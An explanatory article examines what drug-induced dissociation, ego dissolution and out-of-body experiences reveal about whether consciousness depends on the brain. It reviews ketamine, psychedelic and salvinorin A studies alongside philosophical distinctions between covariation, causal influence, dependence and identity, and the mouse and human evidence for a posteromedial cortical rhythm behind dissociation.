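# Do drug-induced dissociation and out-of-body experiences show that consciousness depends on the brain?

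## The drugs, the states they produce and the question they raise

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that doctors also give, in smaller doses, for depression. At those doses people stay awake, but many feel detached from their thoughts, their body or the room around them. Some have an out-of-body experience (OBE), in which they seem to perceive the world from outside their physical body. Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD produce related states, including a loss of the sense of being a self. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what these states reveal about consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain.

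Olivola, Prodi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Experiences of Esketamine-Induced Dissociation in Patients with Treatment-Resistant Depression*, interviewed 36 people in northern Italy who were taking a nasal spray of esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms. One patient recalled, "I saw myself curled up in the chair, small and soft." The patient felt compassion for the figure, who was "me, but not quite".

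People draw opposite conclusions from a report like this. Some reason that a chemical altered the patient's brain, and with it the patient's sense of who and where they were, so the brain produces experience. Others take the report more literally. They reason that something that was "me" looked at the body from outside it, so the mind can separate from the body. A less literal version of this view is that the brain normally filters a consciousness it does not produce, and the drug weakened that filtering.

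People who have had OBEs are similarly divided. In the interview study *Out-of-body experiences*, one participant attributed the experience to ketamine alone and four had no explanation. The other five offered tentative ideas, including contact with a universal consciousness and movement through other planes and dimensions.

The face-value reading may be very old. In *Out-of-Body Experiences as the Origin of the Concept of a “Soul”*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2005) proposed that people in many cultures arrived at the idea of a soul because some of them had OBEs and described them truthfully. He does not think a soul left anyone's body. On his account, the brain maintains a self-model, a representation of the whole person that people normally don't recognize as a representation, and this model becomes inaccurate during an OBE. People can therefore accurately describe how an OBE seemed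 to them while being mistaken about what happened.

### Three families of drug

Dissociative drugs, such as ketamine, PCP and nitrous oxide (laughing gas), block the NMDA receptor, a receptor on brain cells for the chemical messenger glutamate. Hack, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ketamine’s acute effects on negative brain states*, gave 13 healthy volunteers the standard antidepressant dose of ketamine, a tenth of that dose, and a placebo. Only the full dose raised ratings of detachment from the body and surroundings clearly above placebo. One volunteer felt "like a 2D character"; another seemed to see their own thoughts "from a distant perspective". Ratings of bliss and anxiety both rose at the full dose, and the patients covered by the review *Patients’ Voices on Ketamine for Treatment-Resistant Depression* describe anything from calm and lightness to panic.

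Classic psychedelics (LSD, psilocybin, mescaline and DMT) act mainly by stimulating the serotonin 5-HT2A receptor. Users typically report moving geometric patterns, a feeling of insight and, when the effect is strong, a weakening of the boundary between self and world. Ley, Holze and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative acute effects of mescaline, lysergic acid diethylamide, and psilocybin*, gave 32 healthy people LSD, psilocybin, mescaline and a placebo in random order, at least ten days apart, without telling them which they were getting. The first 16 took a dose of mescaline that turned out to be too weak. Among the doses of comparable strength, the researchers found no significant difference in peak ratings on any questionnaire, although with only 16 people on the higher mescaline dose they could have missed a small one. The duration of the effects clearly differed. DMT's effects are much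 shorter than those of the other three. When it is injected into a vein, they peak within 2 to 10 minutes and end after about 20, according to the review *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation*.

Salvinorin A belongs to neither family. It comes from *Salvia divinorum*, a plant that the Mazatec people of Mexico use in ritual, and it activates the kappa-opioid receptor. In *The Acute Effects of the Atypical Dissociative Hallucinogen Salvinorin A*, Doss, May and colleagues (2020) had 12 men with long experience of hallucinogens inhale the vapour in a brain scanner. Inhaled salvinorin A causes intense detachment from body and surroundings, often with dense amnesia, and users' accounts resemble near-death experiences more closely than accounts of classic psychedelics do. The drug is also incapacitating, and the researchers dropped another volunteer after a single dose because she moved too much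 and remembered too little. The review *Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics of Salvinorin A and Salvia divinorum* lists OBEs among the plant's short-term effects.

| Drug | Action | Dose | Time course | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine, by vein | Blocks NMDA receptors | 0.5 mg per kg of body weight over 40 minutes | Dissociation from about 5 minutes, usually gone within an hour | Hack and colleagues |
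| Mescaline, by mouth | Stimulates 5-HT2A receptors | 500 mg | 11.1 hours on average | Ley and colleagues |
| LSD, by mouth | Stimulates 5-HT2A receptors | 100 µg | 8.2 hours on average | Ley and colleagues |
| Psilocybin, by mouth | Stimulates 5-HT2A receptors | 20 mg | 4.9 hours on average | Ley and colleagues |
| Salvinorin A, inhaled | Stimulates kappa-opioid receptors | 15 µg per kg of body weight | Peak at 1–2 minutes, largely over by 15–20 | Doss and colleagues |

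Researchers agree more on which receptors these drugs act on than on what to call the drugs. Some reserve "psychedelic" for drugs that stimulate the 5-HT2A receptor, while others would call ketamine a "glutamatergic psychedelic". Ostrand, Nour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining 'psychedelic'* that the word names a kind of experience, so the experience a drug produces should decide whether the word applies. A panel of experts wrote 18 statements, six that they thought typical of psilocybin, six of ketamine and six of MDMA (ecstasy). The 206 participants, who had taken each drug at least three times, rated how well the statements fitted their own experiences. The ratings fell into three groups, one for each drug. An algorithm could identify the drug from a person's scores on the three groups about 80 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Psilocybin stood out for visions and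 psychological insight, and ketamine for dissociation (floating, clumsy movement, and detachment from body and emotions).

Some of that separation comes from the study's design, since the panel picked statements that seemed specific to one drug and the raters knew what they had taken. The separation also blurred at very high doses. Heavy doses of ketamine scored about as high on visions and insight as the lightest doses of psilocybin, and heavy doses of psilocybin were about as dissociative as light doses of ketamine. This may be because high doses also act on other receptors, or because people had already given the expected items top marks and could raise only the others. Either way, ketamine is best classed as a dissociative drug that can have psychedelic effects, and knowing which receptor a drug acts on is not enough to predict exactly what its user will feel.

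### Three states, with and without drugs

Dissociation is a state in which a person feels detached from their thoughts, feelings, body or surroundings while still aware. Clinicians call it depersonalisation when the person feels detached from their own mind or body, and derealisation when the world seems unreal.

In an out-of-body experience, whatever its cause, a person seems to perceive the world from outside their physical body. They still have a point of view and usually a sense of self, but both seem to be located outside the body, which they may see as another object.

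Ego dissolution is a reported loss of the sense of being a self separate from the world. No observer seems to remain, as with the esketamine patient who told Olivola and colleagues, "I wasn't in the room—I was the room".

Esketamine can produce all three. Of the 36 esketamine patients, 20 described changes in how they felt their body or the space around them. Most of these 20 felt they were floating or weightless, a smaller number had OBEs, and several felt they had merged with their surroundings. Autoscopy is related to OBEs, but people who experience it see a double of themselves while still feeling located inside their own body.

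None of these states requires a drug. Metzinger retells the case of the Swiss biochemist Waelti, who woke at about three in the morning unable to move, a condition called sleep paralysis. He tried to roll over and felt something other than his body roll. He landed on the floor beside the bed, surprised that there was no bump. A woman with epilepsy had a convulsive seizure at the department store where she worked and found herself floating just below the ceiling, watching her body jerk and overhearing her boss give instructions about her timecard. A runner training for a marathon felt as if she were watching herself from above the treetops. Doctors have also triggered OBEs by stimulating the brain electrically, and some people revived after their hearts have stopped describe floating above the scene.

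Surveys cited by Metzinger found that about one person in ten, and one student in four, has had an out-of-body experience (OBE). Most of them were not ill. The explanation for OBEs therefore cannot be specific to ketamine. We would expect a variety of triggers if they all disturbed the same process in the brain, but someone who believes the mind can separate from the body can reply that there are many ways to cause the separation.

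### Questionnaires and interviews

Researchers usually measure dissociation with the Clinician-Administered Dissociative States Scale (CADSS), which psychiatrists devised for patients with traumatic stress. In the most common version, people rate 19 experiences from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), for a total between 0 and 76. Twelve of the items concern derealisation, five depersonalisation and two amnesia. Taujanskaite and Kamboj (2026), in *Development and validation of a short-form (6-item) version*, point out that in practice the scale measures little besides derealisation and depersonalisation. Filling it in can also disturb a fragile state, and a drug that slows and distracts people may affect their answers. Their six-item version is less of a burden on participants but covers an even narrower range of experiences.

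The scale's main advantage is that it is widely used. Brake, Wieder and colleagues (2025), in *The Induction of Dissociative States*, pooled 123 articles and expressed each effect as the gap between a group and its controls in standard deviations. The effect was 1.51 for ketamine and 1.16 for psychedelics, though the psychedelic figure rests on 68 people. Without any drug, patients with the dissociative or complex forms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) scored 1.34 above controls, and gazing into a mirror produced an effect of 0.94. The ketamine, PTSD and mirror figures are probably somewhat too high, because the pattern of results suggests that small studies with weak effects went unpublished. Still, if psychedelics and PTSD both come this close to ketamine, a high CADSS score can't identify a state that only dissociative drugs produce.

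Researchers also dispute whether a trauma scale suits drug states. Olivola and colleagues doubt it, since most of their patients found the experience neutral or even welcome, and the scale measures its intensity but not what it meant to the person. Taujanskaite and Kamboj answer that the ratings of people on ketamine or nitrous oxide group together in much the same way as those of PTSD patients. The two points are compatible, because two people may report the same detachment, one with relief and the other with dread.

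For psychedelics, the standard instrument is the Altered States of Consciousness scale, which the Zurich researcher Adolf Dittrich began developing in the 1970s. Its full version has 94 statements, each rated from 0 to 100, and five broad dimensions, including "oceanic boundlessness" and "anxious ego dissolution". A 2010 re-analysis sorted 42 of the statements into 11 narrower scales, including one for disembodiment, but these did not fit together with Dittrich's dimensions. In *The 3D-ASCr scale*, Stocker, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) used 901 completed questionnaires to group ten of the 11 scales into positive, distressing and perceptual effects. The remaining scale, anxiety, did not fit, mainly because their volunteers reported so little of it.

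The term "ego dissolution" can mislead because questionnaires use it for different experiences. Dittrich's "anxious ego dissolution" scale measures distress, such as alienation and loss of control over one's thoughts. The separate Ego-Dissolution Inventory has eight items, such as "All sense of self and identity dissolved", and *Enhanced meaning in life following psychedelic use* reports that the inventory's scores rise and fall with reports of mystical unity. So "ego dissolution" may mean something close to panic in one trial and close to bliss in another. Anyone who wants to match it to something in the brain has to check which questionnaire the trial used.

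Interviews let people describe experiences that no questionnaire item anticipated, but they depend on memory. Olivola's team spoke to patients up to a week after a session. In a micro-phenomenological interview, a trained interviewer leads a person back through the experience moment by moment. Researchers using this method try to start as soon as the drug wears off. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness* used this approach with a short-acting relative of DMT, partly to reduce confabulation and after-the-fact interpretation. For *Micro-phenomenology of immersion and perceived presences under DMT*, interviewers also showed people the ratings they had given during the experience, to help them recall the order of events. These methods are improvements, but they can't recover what a drug like salvinorin A has kept a person from remembering.

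Expectation is harder to remove, because it may shape the experience itself as well as the later account. The review *A unified model of ketamine's dissociative and psychedelic properties* covers a trial of ketamine for alcohol dependence in which participants' hopes for the infusion and their spiritual beliefs seemed to influence what they experienced. People who already believe in a soul may be more likely to feel that they are one. Scores and transcripts are evidence of how the experience seemed to participants, but even careful ones cannot establish whether anything left the body.

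### Four views of what a mind is

How much people read into that evidence depends partly on their view of the mind. Physicalists hold that everything, including experience, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. For them, the esketamine patient's view of the chair was something the patient's brain did.

Substance dualists hold that the mind is a non-physical thing. They can accept all the drug effects above, because a drug that interferes with the brain would also affect a mind that works through it.

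Property dualists don't believe in any such extra thing, but they hold that experience is a non-physical property of a physical thing such as the brain. A property can't exist apart from the thing it belongs to, so this view gives little support to the idea that the mind leaves the body.

Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental and that brains and drugs are appearances within it. On this view, the link between taking ketamine and seeming to float out of a chair is a regular pattern among mental things.

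People in all four camps can agree that ketamine changes experience. The dependence thesis is the stronger claim that a person needs a functioning brain to have any conscious experience. It does not divide the four views cleanly, because a property dualist can accept it, and so can a substance dualist who thinks the mind goes blank whenever the brain stops. How far drug reports support the thesis varies with the meaning of "depend", because consciousness could depend on the brain for its character without depending on it for its existence.

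## What it can mean for experience to depend on the brain

The sentence "experience depends on the brain" can express four different claims. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. Covariation: a person's experience cannot change unless something in the brain changes.
2. Causal influence: intervening on the brain changes experience.
3. The dependence thesis: nobody has any conscious experience without a functioning brain.
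4. Identity: experience is brain activity.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the next, and much of the disagreement about ketamine and psychedelics comes from assuming that it is.

### The four claims in detail

Philosophers call covariation of this kind supervenience. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), applied to brains and experience, comes to this:

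□ ∀x ∀y [B(x) = B(y) → E(x) = E(y)]

Here x and y are living people at particular moments, B(x) is the complete state of x's brain, and E(x) is everything x is experiencing. The box means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "if … then". So any two living people in exactly the same brain state must have the same experience, and so must one person who is in the same brain state at two different times. This does not imply that people with the same experience must have the same brain state. Many physicalists accept that two people can feel the same pain while their brains differ in the details, as Bennett (2025) points out in *Supervenience*.

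The restriction to living people matters because, if x and y could be anything, the formula would imply that all things without brains are alike in experience. A paper bag presumably has no experience, so a disembodied mind would have none either, and we would have proved the dependence thesis just by our choice of formula. Someone who believes that the mind survives death can accept only the restricted version.

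Philosophers also disagree about how strong the "necessarily" is. Physicalists think zombies, exact physical copies of conscious people that have no experience, could not exist in any possible world. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks they are possible in principle, though the laws of nature rule them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone accepts covariation of some strength, including Cartesian dualists.

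Causal influence, unlike correlation, has a direction. On the interventionist account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. To show that the brain causally influences experience, researchers have to change the brain and see whether experience changes. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, observes that even dualists can agree that this works.

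The dependence thesis is about whether there is any experience at all. Gennaro and Fishman (2015) name and defend it in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, and they take it to rule out life after death.

Identity is a different relation from causal influence. Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, argue that a cause is always distinct from its effect, so the same brain process cannot both cause an experience and be that experience. In their example, signals in C-fibres, nerve fibres that run to the spinal cord, precede pain and cause it, while the pain itself is the later activity of a system in the brain. The common phrase "the brain produces experience" blurs this distinction. A physicalist who accepts identity should say that a drug causes a change in brain activity and that the changed activity is the new experience.

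Some physicalists prefer the looser claim that brain activity constitutes experience, meaning roughly that experience is made of brain activity, even if one type of experience can involve different types of brain activity.

### Why the weaker claims do not establish identity

Two things can covary even when they are plainly different. A circle's area cannot change without a change in its radius, but an area is not a length. Bennett uses this case to show that supervenience is only a pattern of covariation. The area and the radius each vary with the other, but they can't both determine each other. She quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who says of the pattern, "What is interesting is the reason why it holds."

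Causal influence doesn't establish identity either, and neither does necessity. Turning a radio's volume knob changes the sound in a fine-grained and predictable way, but the knob is not the sound. A candle flame needs oxygen, but the flame is not the oxygen. So someone could accept that experience varies with the brain, responds to changes in it and would stop without it, and still deny without contradiction that experience is brain activity.

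The claim that the brain influences experience is also weaker than the dependence thesis. Mckilliam discusses a car with a turbocharger, which feeds compressed air to the engine. Interfering with the turbocharger changes how the car runs, but many cars run without one. Similarly, changing the brain could change experience even if some experience were possible without a brain.

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart went further in 1906. He argued that even if we can't think without a brain while we have bodies, it doesn't follow that we couldn't think after losing them, since we might need a brain only because we have a body. Gennaro and Fishman reply that, on this view, no possible evidence from neuroscience could count against survival, and that the mere possibility of something is no reason to believe it. They are right that McTaggart gives no positive reason to expect survival. But he is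 right that the conclusion doesn't follow, and they concede something close to this when they describe the dependence thesis as the best explanation of the evidence, which falls short of proof.

Mckilliam thinks experiments can help distinguish what constitutes an experience from what causes it. Researchers can work from the bottom up, by changing a part of the brain and observing what happens to experience, or from the top down, by inducing an experience and observing that part. When the results match, this is some evidence that the part belongs to the mechanism of the experience and isn't merely an earlier cause. A car's turbocharger passes this test, but its starter motor fails because revving a running engine does nothing to it.

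The fusiform face area, a patch of the brain's surface that responds strongly to faces, meets this standard well. It becomes more active when people consciously see faces, damage to it can impair the experience of faces in particular, and stimulating it alters how faces look. But being part of the mechanism of an experience doesn't make it the experience itself, since hardly anyone thinks that a fusiform face area kept active in a dish would see anything.

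The method can also mislead. A rat with a damaged motor cortex can't run a maze, but that doesn't make the motor cortex part of its spatial memory. Drug studies have the same problem, since some of the brain activity that accompanies a high dissociation score may come from noticing and reporting the experience. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, is more pessimistic and sees no evident way to separate what constitutes consciousness from what merely accompanies it.

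In 1983, the philosopher Joseph Levine named a problem he called the explanatory gap. Even if we knew exactly which brain process went with the taste of pineapple, we would still struggle to say why that process goes with that taste, or with any taste. Levine took the gap to be mainly a limit on our understanding and did not conclude that physicalism is false. Chalmers, who calls the underlying difficulty "the hard problem", leans towards property dualism. In *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) doubt that psychedelics can help with this problem, but they expect the drugs to be useful for studying how experience, behaviour and brain function are related.

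### Who accepts which claim

| View | Covariation | Causal influence | Dependence thesis | Identity or constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Yes | Yes | Almost always | Yes |
| Property dualism | Yes, as a law of nature | Yes | Yes, in its usual form | No |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes, as a law of nature | Yes, but only from brain to experience | Yes | No |
| Substance dualism with survival after death | Only while the mind has a body | Yes | No | No |
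| Transmission (filter) theory | Only while the brain is transmitting | Yes | No | No |
| Idealism | Yes, as a regular pattern | Yes, in the interventionist sense | Varies | No |

Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical. Like property dualism, it is a form of dualism, and Gennaro and Fishman stress that neither view conflicts with the dependence thesis. So evidence for the dependence thesis counts against survival and the versions of dualism that include it, but not against dualism as such.

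A physicalist can also reject the dependence thesis. Gennaro and Fishman consider the idea that brain activity creates an energy field of consciousness that outlasts the body. Such a field would be physical, so believing in it is compatible with physicalism. They find no evidence that one exists, and the view has few defenders, but it shows that whether experience is physical and whether it needs a brain are separate questions.

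Drug studies are best at establishing that the brain causally influences experience. This is true on all of these views, including the transmission view, which William James contrasted with the view that the brain produces consciousness.

### Changing an experience and abolishing it

Early in the modern science of consciousness, the philosopher John Searle warned that changing what a creature is conscious of is different from changing whether it is conscious, and Mckilliam repeats this warning. The difference is like that between a radio's volume knob, which changes how the radio sounds, and its power switch, which turns it on or off.

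Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* separates the brain mechanisms behind a particular content of experience, such as a colour or a face, from the full set behind a whole experience. To find the full set, researchers compare conscious states with unconscious ones, such as dreaming with dreamless sleep. Both sets of mechanisms differ from background conditions, such as blood flow and the brainstem's arousal systems, which a person typically needs to be conscious at all.

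Ketamine at antidepressant doses and psychedelics at ordinary doses change what experience is like. They can alter many aspects of experience at once, as being drunk or dreaming does. But the person is still conscious, and several volunteers in Hack and colleagues' study described their experiences during the infusion.

Ego dissolution is no exception, even though people report that the self disappeared. The sense of self is only one feature of experience, and the state still felt like something, or they would have had nothing to report.

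A larger dose of ketamine makes a patient unresponsive. This bears on whether there is any experience, but only indirectly, because an unresponsive patient may be having experiences that they can't report and won't remember. Gennaro and Fishman cautiously write that in general anaesthesia, dreamless sleep and coma awareness "may be minimal or absent". An anaesthetised brain also goes on working in many respects, so anaesthesia can help to show which kinds of brain activity go with consciousness. But the dependence thesis also covers the case in which the brain does nothing. To get from altered contents to that case, a defender of the thesis has to extrapolate from the loss of particular abilities to the loss of everything. That inference may be reasonable, but researchers don't observe its conclusion in a drug trial.

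### What a drug can isolate

Even for causal influence, a drug is a blunt tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four conditions that an intervention I must meet if it is to show that X causes Y:

- I alone sets the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
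- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path through X.

The encyclopedia's example of a failure is a drug that has no chemical effect but helps patients recover because they expect it to. The experimenter caused the recovery by giving them the drug, but the chemical they swallowed did not cause it.

Let I be an infusion of ketamine and Y the feeling of detachment. Randomising the order of drug and placebo meets the third condition, since nobody then gets ketamine because they already felt odd. The second condition is harder to meet, and how hard depends on X. If X is ketamine's blocking of the NMDA receptor, then expectation, side effects and the drug's action on other receptors could also cause Y without involving X. If X is just "something in the brain", most of these are no longer alternatives to X, because they very probably work through the brain as well. The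 claim that the brain is involved is therefore much more secure than any claim about which process in it matters.

One way researchers narrow down the rival explanations is to compare ketamine with another drug that has noticeable effects, which makes it harder for participants to tell which one they received. *Effects of a Single Sub-Anesthetic Dose of Ketamine in Tobacco Use Disorder* used midazolam, a sedative. The 18 smokers in the analysis, none of whom had taken ketamine before, had clearly higher dissociation scores during ketamine than during midazolam. Sedation alone evidently doesn't explain the effect, though ketamine's effects are so strange that many of the smokers could probably tell which drug they were on.

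Another way is to vary the dose. In *Ketamine for treatment-resistant post-traumatic stress disorder*, patients received injections of fentanyl, an opioid, and of ketamine at 0.5 and 1.0 mg per kg. Dissociation scores did not rise after fentanyl, rose after the smaller dose of ketamine and rose most after the larger. Expectation alone can't easily explain an effect that grows with the dose. But half an hour after the injection, systolic blood pressure had also risen with the dose of ketamine, by 9.0 points after the smaller and 14.5 after the larger, and had fallen by 6.2 points after fentanyl. The dose comparison alone therefore can't rule out that raised blood pressure makes patients feel detached from their bodies, though few people think it does.

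A second drug can help show how ketamine causes dissociation. Ketamine blocks a receptor for the chemical messenger glutamate, and the epilepsy medicine lamotrigine reduces glutamate release. The review *Ketamine and Lamotrigine Combination in Psychopharmacology* covers a trial in which 19 healthy people took lamotrigine or a placebo before ketamine. Dissociation scores were lower with lamotrigine, which also prevented a change that ketamine caused with the placebo in the signal from part of the frontal cortex. This suggests that glutamate is involved in how ketamine causes detachment.

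Lamotrigine does not provide a clean test, because it also travels through the whole body and doesn't unblock the receptor ketamine blocks. It also doesn't reverse everything ketamine does. *Validation of ketamine as a pharmacological model of thalamic dysconnectivity* examined ketamine's effect on connections with the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Lamotrigine seemed to reduce the effect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

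Local electrical stimulation comes closest to meeting the conditions. In a study that Mckilliam describes, Rangarajan and colleagues applied current to parts of the fusiform gyrus in epilepsy patients and asked them what they noticed. The patients' experience of faces changed, but the rest of their experience did not. Windt, in *Altered Consciousness in Philosophy*, notes that stimulation near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes can induce out-of-body experiences. No drug is circulating in these cases, which mostly rules out explanations that involve the rest of the body. Current can still spread to connected areas, and a brain with epilepsy may not be typical, so the evidence from drugs and stimulation together is more convincing than either is alone.

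### One infusion, four claims

A volunteer given 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine in the trial by Hack and colleagues said, "I felt disconnected from body." Such feelings pass within hours. The meta-analysis *Effects of Low-Dose and Very Low-Dose Ketamine among Patients with Major Depression* reports that 17 percent of patients in its largest trial had significant dissociation just after the infusion, and that all of them recovered within two hours.

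If covariation holds, the volunteer's brain must have changed in some way between the start of the infusion and the moment of detachment. Imaging fits this. In *Concurrent assessment of neurometabolism and brain hemodynamics*, dissociation scores rose with both the dose of S-ketamine and the size of the brain's response. But no scan could refute covariation. If experience changed and the scan did not, a defender could say, often correctly, that the scanner had missed the relevant difference. Covariation also doesn't require the brain to return to exactly its earlier state when the volunteer recovers, since different brain states can go with the same experience.

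The case best supports dependence in the sense of causal influence. The researchers set the dose and randomised the order, and detachment followed the full dose and faded after the infusion stopped. The trial alone doesn't identify the process responsible, but it leaves little doubt that giving the drug changed the experience.

The case is much less informative about the dependence thesis. The volunteer had a working brain and was conscious before, during and after the infusion. At most, the case shows that a change in brain chemistry can disrupt one feature of ordinary experience, the feeling of being connected to one's body. It doesn't show whether all experience would end if the whole brain stopped working.

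A physicalist would say that ketamine altered the volunteer's brain activity and that the altered activity was identical to the feeling of detachment. A property dualist would say that the altered activity gave rise to a non-physical feeling by a law of nature. A substance dualist would say that it acted on a non-physical mind. All three expect the same questionnaire scores, scans and recovery, so a larger trial would not show which view is right. Gennaro and Fishman instead appeal to simplicity, arguing that if brain processes can account for the feeling, we don't need to add a second kind of thing. Property dualists reply that brain processes don't account for the feeling, which is the explanatory gap again.

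## Dissociation and what ketamine does in the brain

Ketamine has many effects on the brain, and placebo-controlled trials don't show which of them makes people feel detached. The most detailed proposal involves a slow rhythm in the posteromedial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain where the two hemispheres face each other. Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues (2020), in *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation*, found the rhythm in mice on ketamine and then in a person with epilepsy whose seizures began with a feeling of dissociation. They propose that dissociation arises when activity in this region is no longer synchronized with activity in most of the rest of the brain.

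### From a blocked receptor to a slow rhythm

The inside of a resting neuron is negatively charged compared with the outside. A neuron fires when enough positive charge flows in. When it is hyperpolarised, meaning more negative than usual, it is less likely to fire. The proposed sequence is:

1. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which normally let positive charge into a neuron when glutamate arrives.
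2. With less positive charge coming in, some neurons become hyperpolarised.
3. Hyperpolarisation opens HCN1 channels. These let positive charge back in until the neuron fires a burst of signals.
4. The HCN1 channels close as the neuron becomes less negative. After the burst it becomes hyperpolarised again, and the cycle repeats one to three times a second.
5. Neurons deep in the retrosplenial cortex, the closest mouse equivalent of the human posteromedial cortex, have many HCN1 channels. They start to fire in this rhythm together, and their activity no longer matches that of most other regions.

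HCN1 channels act as pacemakers here, because they restart the firing without any signal from outside the cell.

The link between the rhythm and experience is more speculative. The human posteromedial cortex is more active when people let their minds wander or think about their own lives than when they do tasks that require attention to the outside world. Vesuna and colleagues suggest that disconnecting this region from the frontal cortex could disturb a person's sense of self. They also suggest that the slow rhythm keeps activity going within each of the separated networks, which might be why people on ketamine stay conscious.

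### The rhythm in mice

The researchers filmed the surface of the brain in mice whose neurons glow when active. Within two minutes of a 50 mg/kg ketamine injection, a 1–3 Hz rhythm appeared in the retrosplenial cortex but not in any other cortical region they filmed. It lasted about 45 minutes. Closer imaging traced it to neurons in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, and showed no such rhythm in layers 2 and 3. Electrodes showed neurons firing together for about a quarter of a second, falling silent for about as long, and then firing again.

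The team also recorded from hundreds of neurons across the brain at once. Before ketamine, activity in nearly every region rose and fell with activity in the retrosplenial cortex. About ten minutes after the injection, most of these correlations had weakened. In the thalamus, two areas that connect with the back of the cortex became more closely coupled to the retrosplenial cortex, while a neighbouring area that projects to the frontal cortex began to oscillate out of phase with the retrosplenial cortex.

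Other drugs helped to show which of ketamine's properties mattered:

| Drug | Type | Effect on the mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine, PCP, MK-801 | Dissociative NMDA blockers | Slow rhythm in the retrosplenial cortex |
| Memantine | Weak NMDA blocker that doesn't cause dissociation in patients | No rhythm |
| LSD | Classic psychedelic | No rhythm |
| Propofol, dexmedetomidine | Anaesthetic and sedative drugs | Waves beyond the retrosplenial cortex |
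| Ketamine with xylazine | Anaesthetic mixture for animals | Waves beyond the retrosplenial cortex |
| Diazepam | Sedative | No rhythm |
| Buprenorphine | Opioid painkiller | No rhythm |

The memantine result suggests that blocking NMDA receptors produces the rhythm only when the block is strong. LSD can also change a person's sense of self but does not produce the rhythm, which suggests that psychedelics change the sense of self through a different mechanism.

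Mice can't report feeling detached, so the researchers looked for behaviour that might correspond to it. A mouse on a plate heated to 55 °C flicks its paw away, which is a reflex, and then licks it, which suggests that the pain bothers it. After 25 or 50 mg/kg of ketamine, mice still flicked their paws but stopped licking them, and they no longer tried to jump off the plate. They walked about and responded to things around them, so they were not anaesthetised. After 13 mg/kg they licked their paws as usual. The rhythm also appeared at 25 mg/kg but not at 13. PCP, like ketamine, stopped the licking but not the flicking, while LSD stopped neither. PCP did not slow the mice down, so sedation is an unlikely explanation.

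### Does the rhythm cause the behaviour?

The matching thresholds could be a coincidence, so Vesuna and colleagues tried to produce the rhythm without ketamine. They gave layer 5 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex light-sensitive proteins, so that blue light activated the neurons and yellow light silenced them. Alternating the two colours made the neurons fire at 2 Hz. Compared with mice that lacked the proteins, these mice licked their paws less but flicked them just as often. The same light pattern had no such effect in the cortex that processes touch.

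A third group of mice had the proteins but received the light in a random pattern. They licked an intermediate amount, and the difference between rhythmic and random light was not significant. However, rhythmic light reduced struggling more than random light did when the mice hung by their tails. Unlike ketamine, it did not reduce their interest in an unfamiliar mouse. Activity in this region can therefore produce part of ketamine's effect on behaviour, but the evidence that the activity must be rhythmic is weaker.

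The researchers also tried removing the supposed pacemaker. They first silenced the input from the thalamus, which drives some other brain rhythms. The retrosplenial rhythm became stronger, so it probably doesn't come from the thalamus. They then deleted the gene for either the HCN1 channel or the NMDA receptor in the retrosplenial cortex only. Ketamine still acted normally on the rest of the brain, but the rhythm was much weaker in both groups. At a dose of 50 mg/kg, the mice without HCN1 in this region went back to licking their paws, but those without the NMDA receptor did not.

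This is good evidence that the rhythm and the change in licking both depend on HCN1 channels in one small part of the mouse brain. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker. If blocking NMDA receptors on these neurons were enough to start the rhythm, deleting the receptors should also start it. But before they were given ketamine, mice without the receptors had about as much slow activity as normal mice. This may be because their brains had four weeks to adjust to the deletion.

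Ketamine may instead act first on parvalbumin interneurons, which inhibit the neurons around them. In the experiments in *Dissociation-related behaviors in mice*, ketamine made these cells in the retrosplenial cortex less active. Using light to inhibit them, without ketamine, produced the 1–3 Hz rhythm and some of the dissociation-like behaviour. So the rhythm may start because layer 5 neurons lose inhibition, lose excitation, or both.

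According to the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, ketamine directly inhibits HCN1 channels at the concentrations doctors use. The rhythm seems to need these channels, so the proposal can only be right if enough of them keep working despite the drug.

### One patient with epilepsy

The human evidence in the 2020 study came from a single patient. Doctors had implanted electrodes in many parts of the patient's brain to find where the seizures started. Each seizure began with an aura, a warning sensation that for this patient was a feeling of dissociation. During the auras, a 3.4 Hz rhythm appeared deep in the posteromedial cortex and in no other region with electrodes. It appeared on both sides of the brain, although the seizures started on the right.

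The doctors also passed currents through individual electrodes for a little over a second on average. At the sites that had shown the rhythm, 11 of 13 stimulations produced a dissociative aura, compared with 1 of 105 at all other sites in the cortex. The patient also reported an aura after 1 of 26 sham stimulations, in which no current flowed, but that one came right after a real stimulation that had caused a strong aura.

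Stimulation on the right felt like the start of a seizure, while stimulation on the left caused detachment without that sense of threat. "It's like being weightless in your own mind as a personality," the patient said. The patient also compared it to being a pilot who has lost control of a plane but can still see the gauges.

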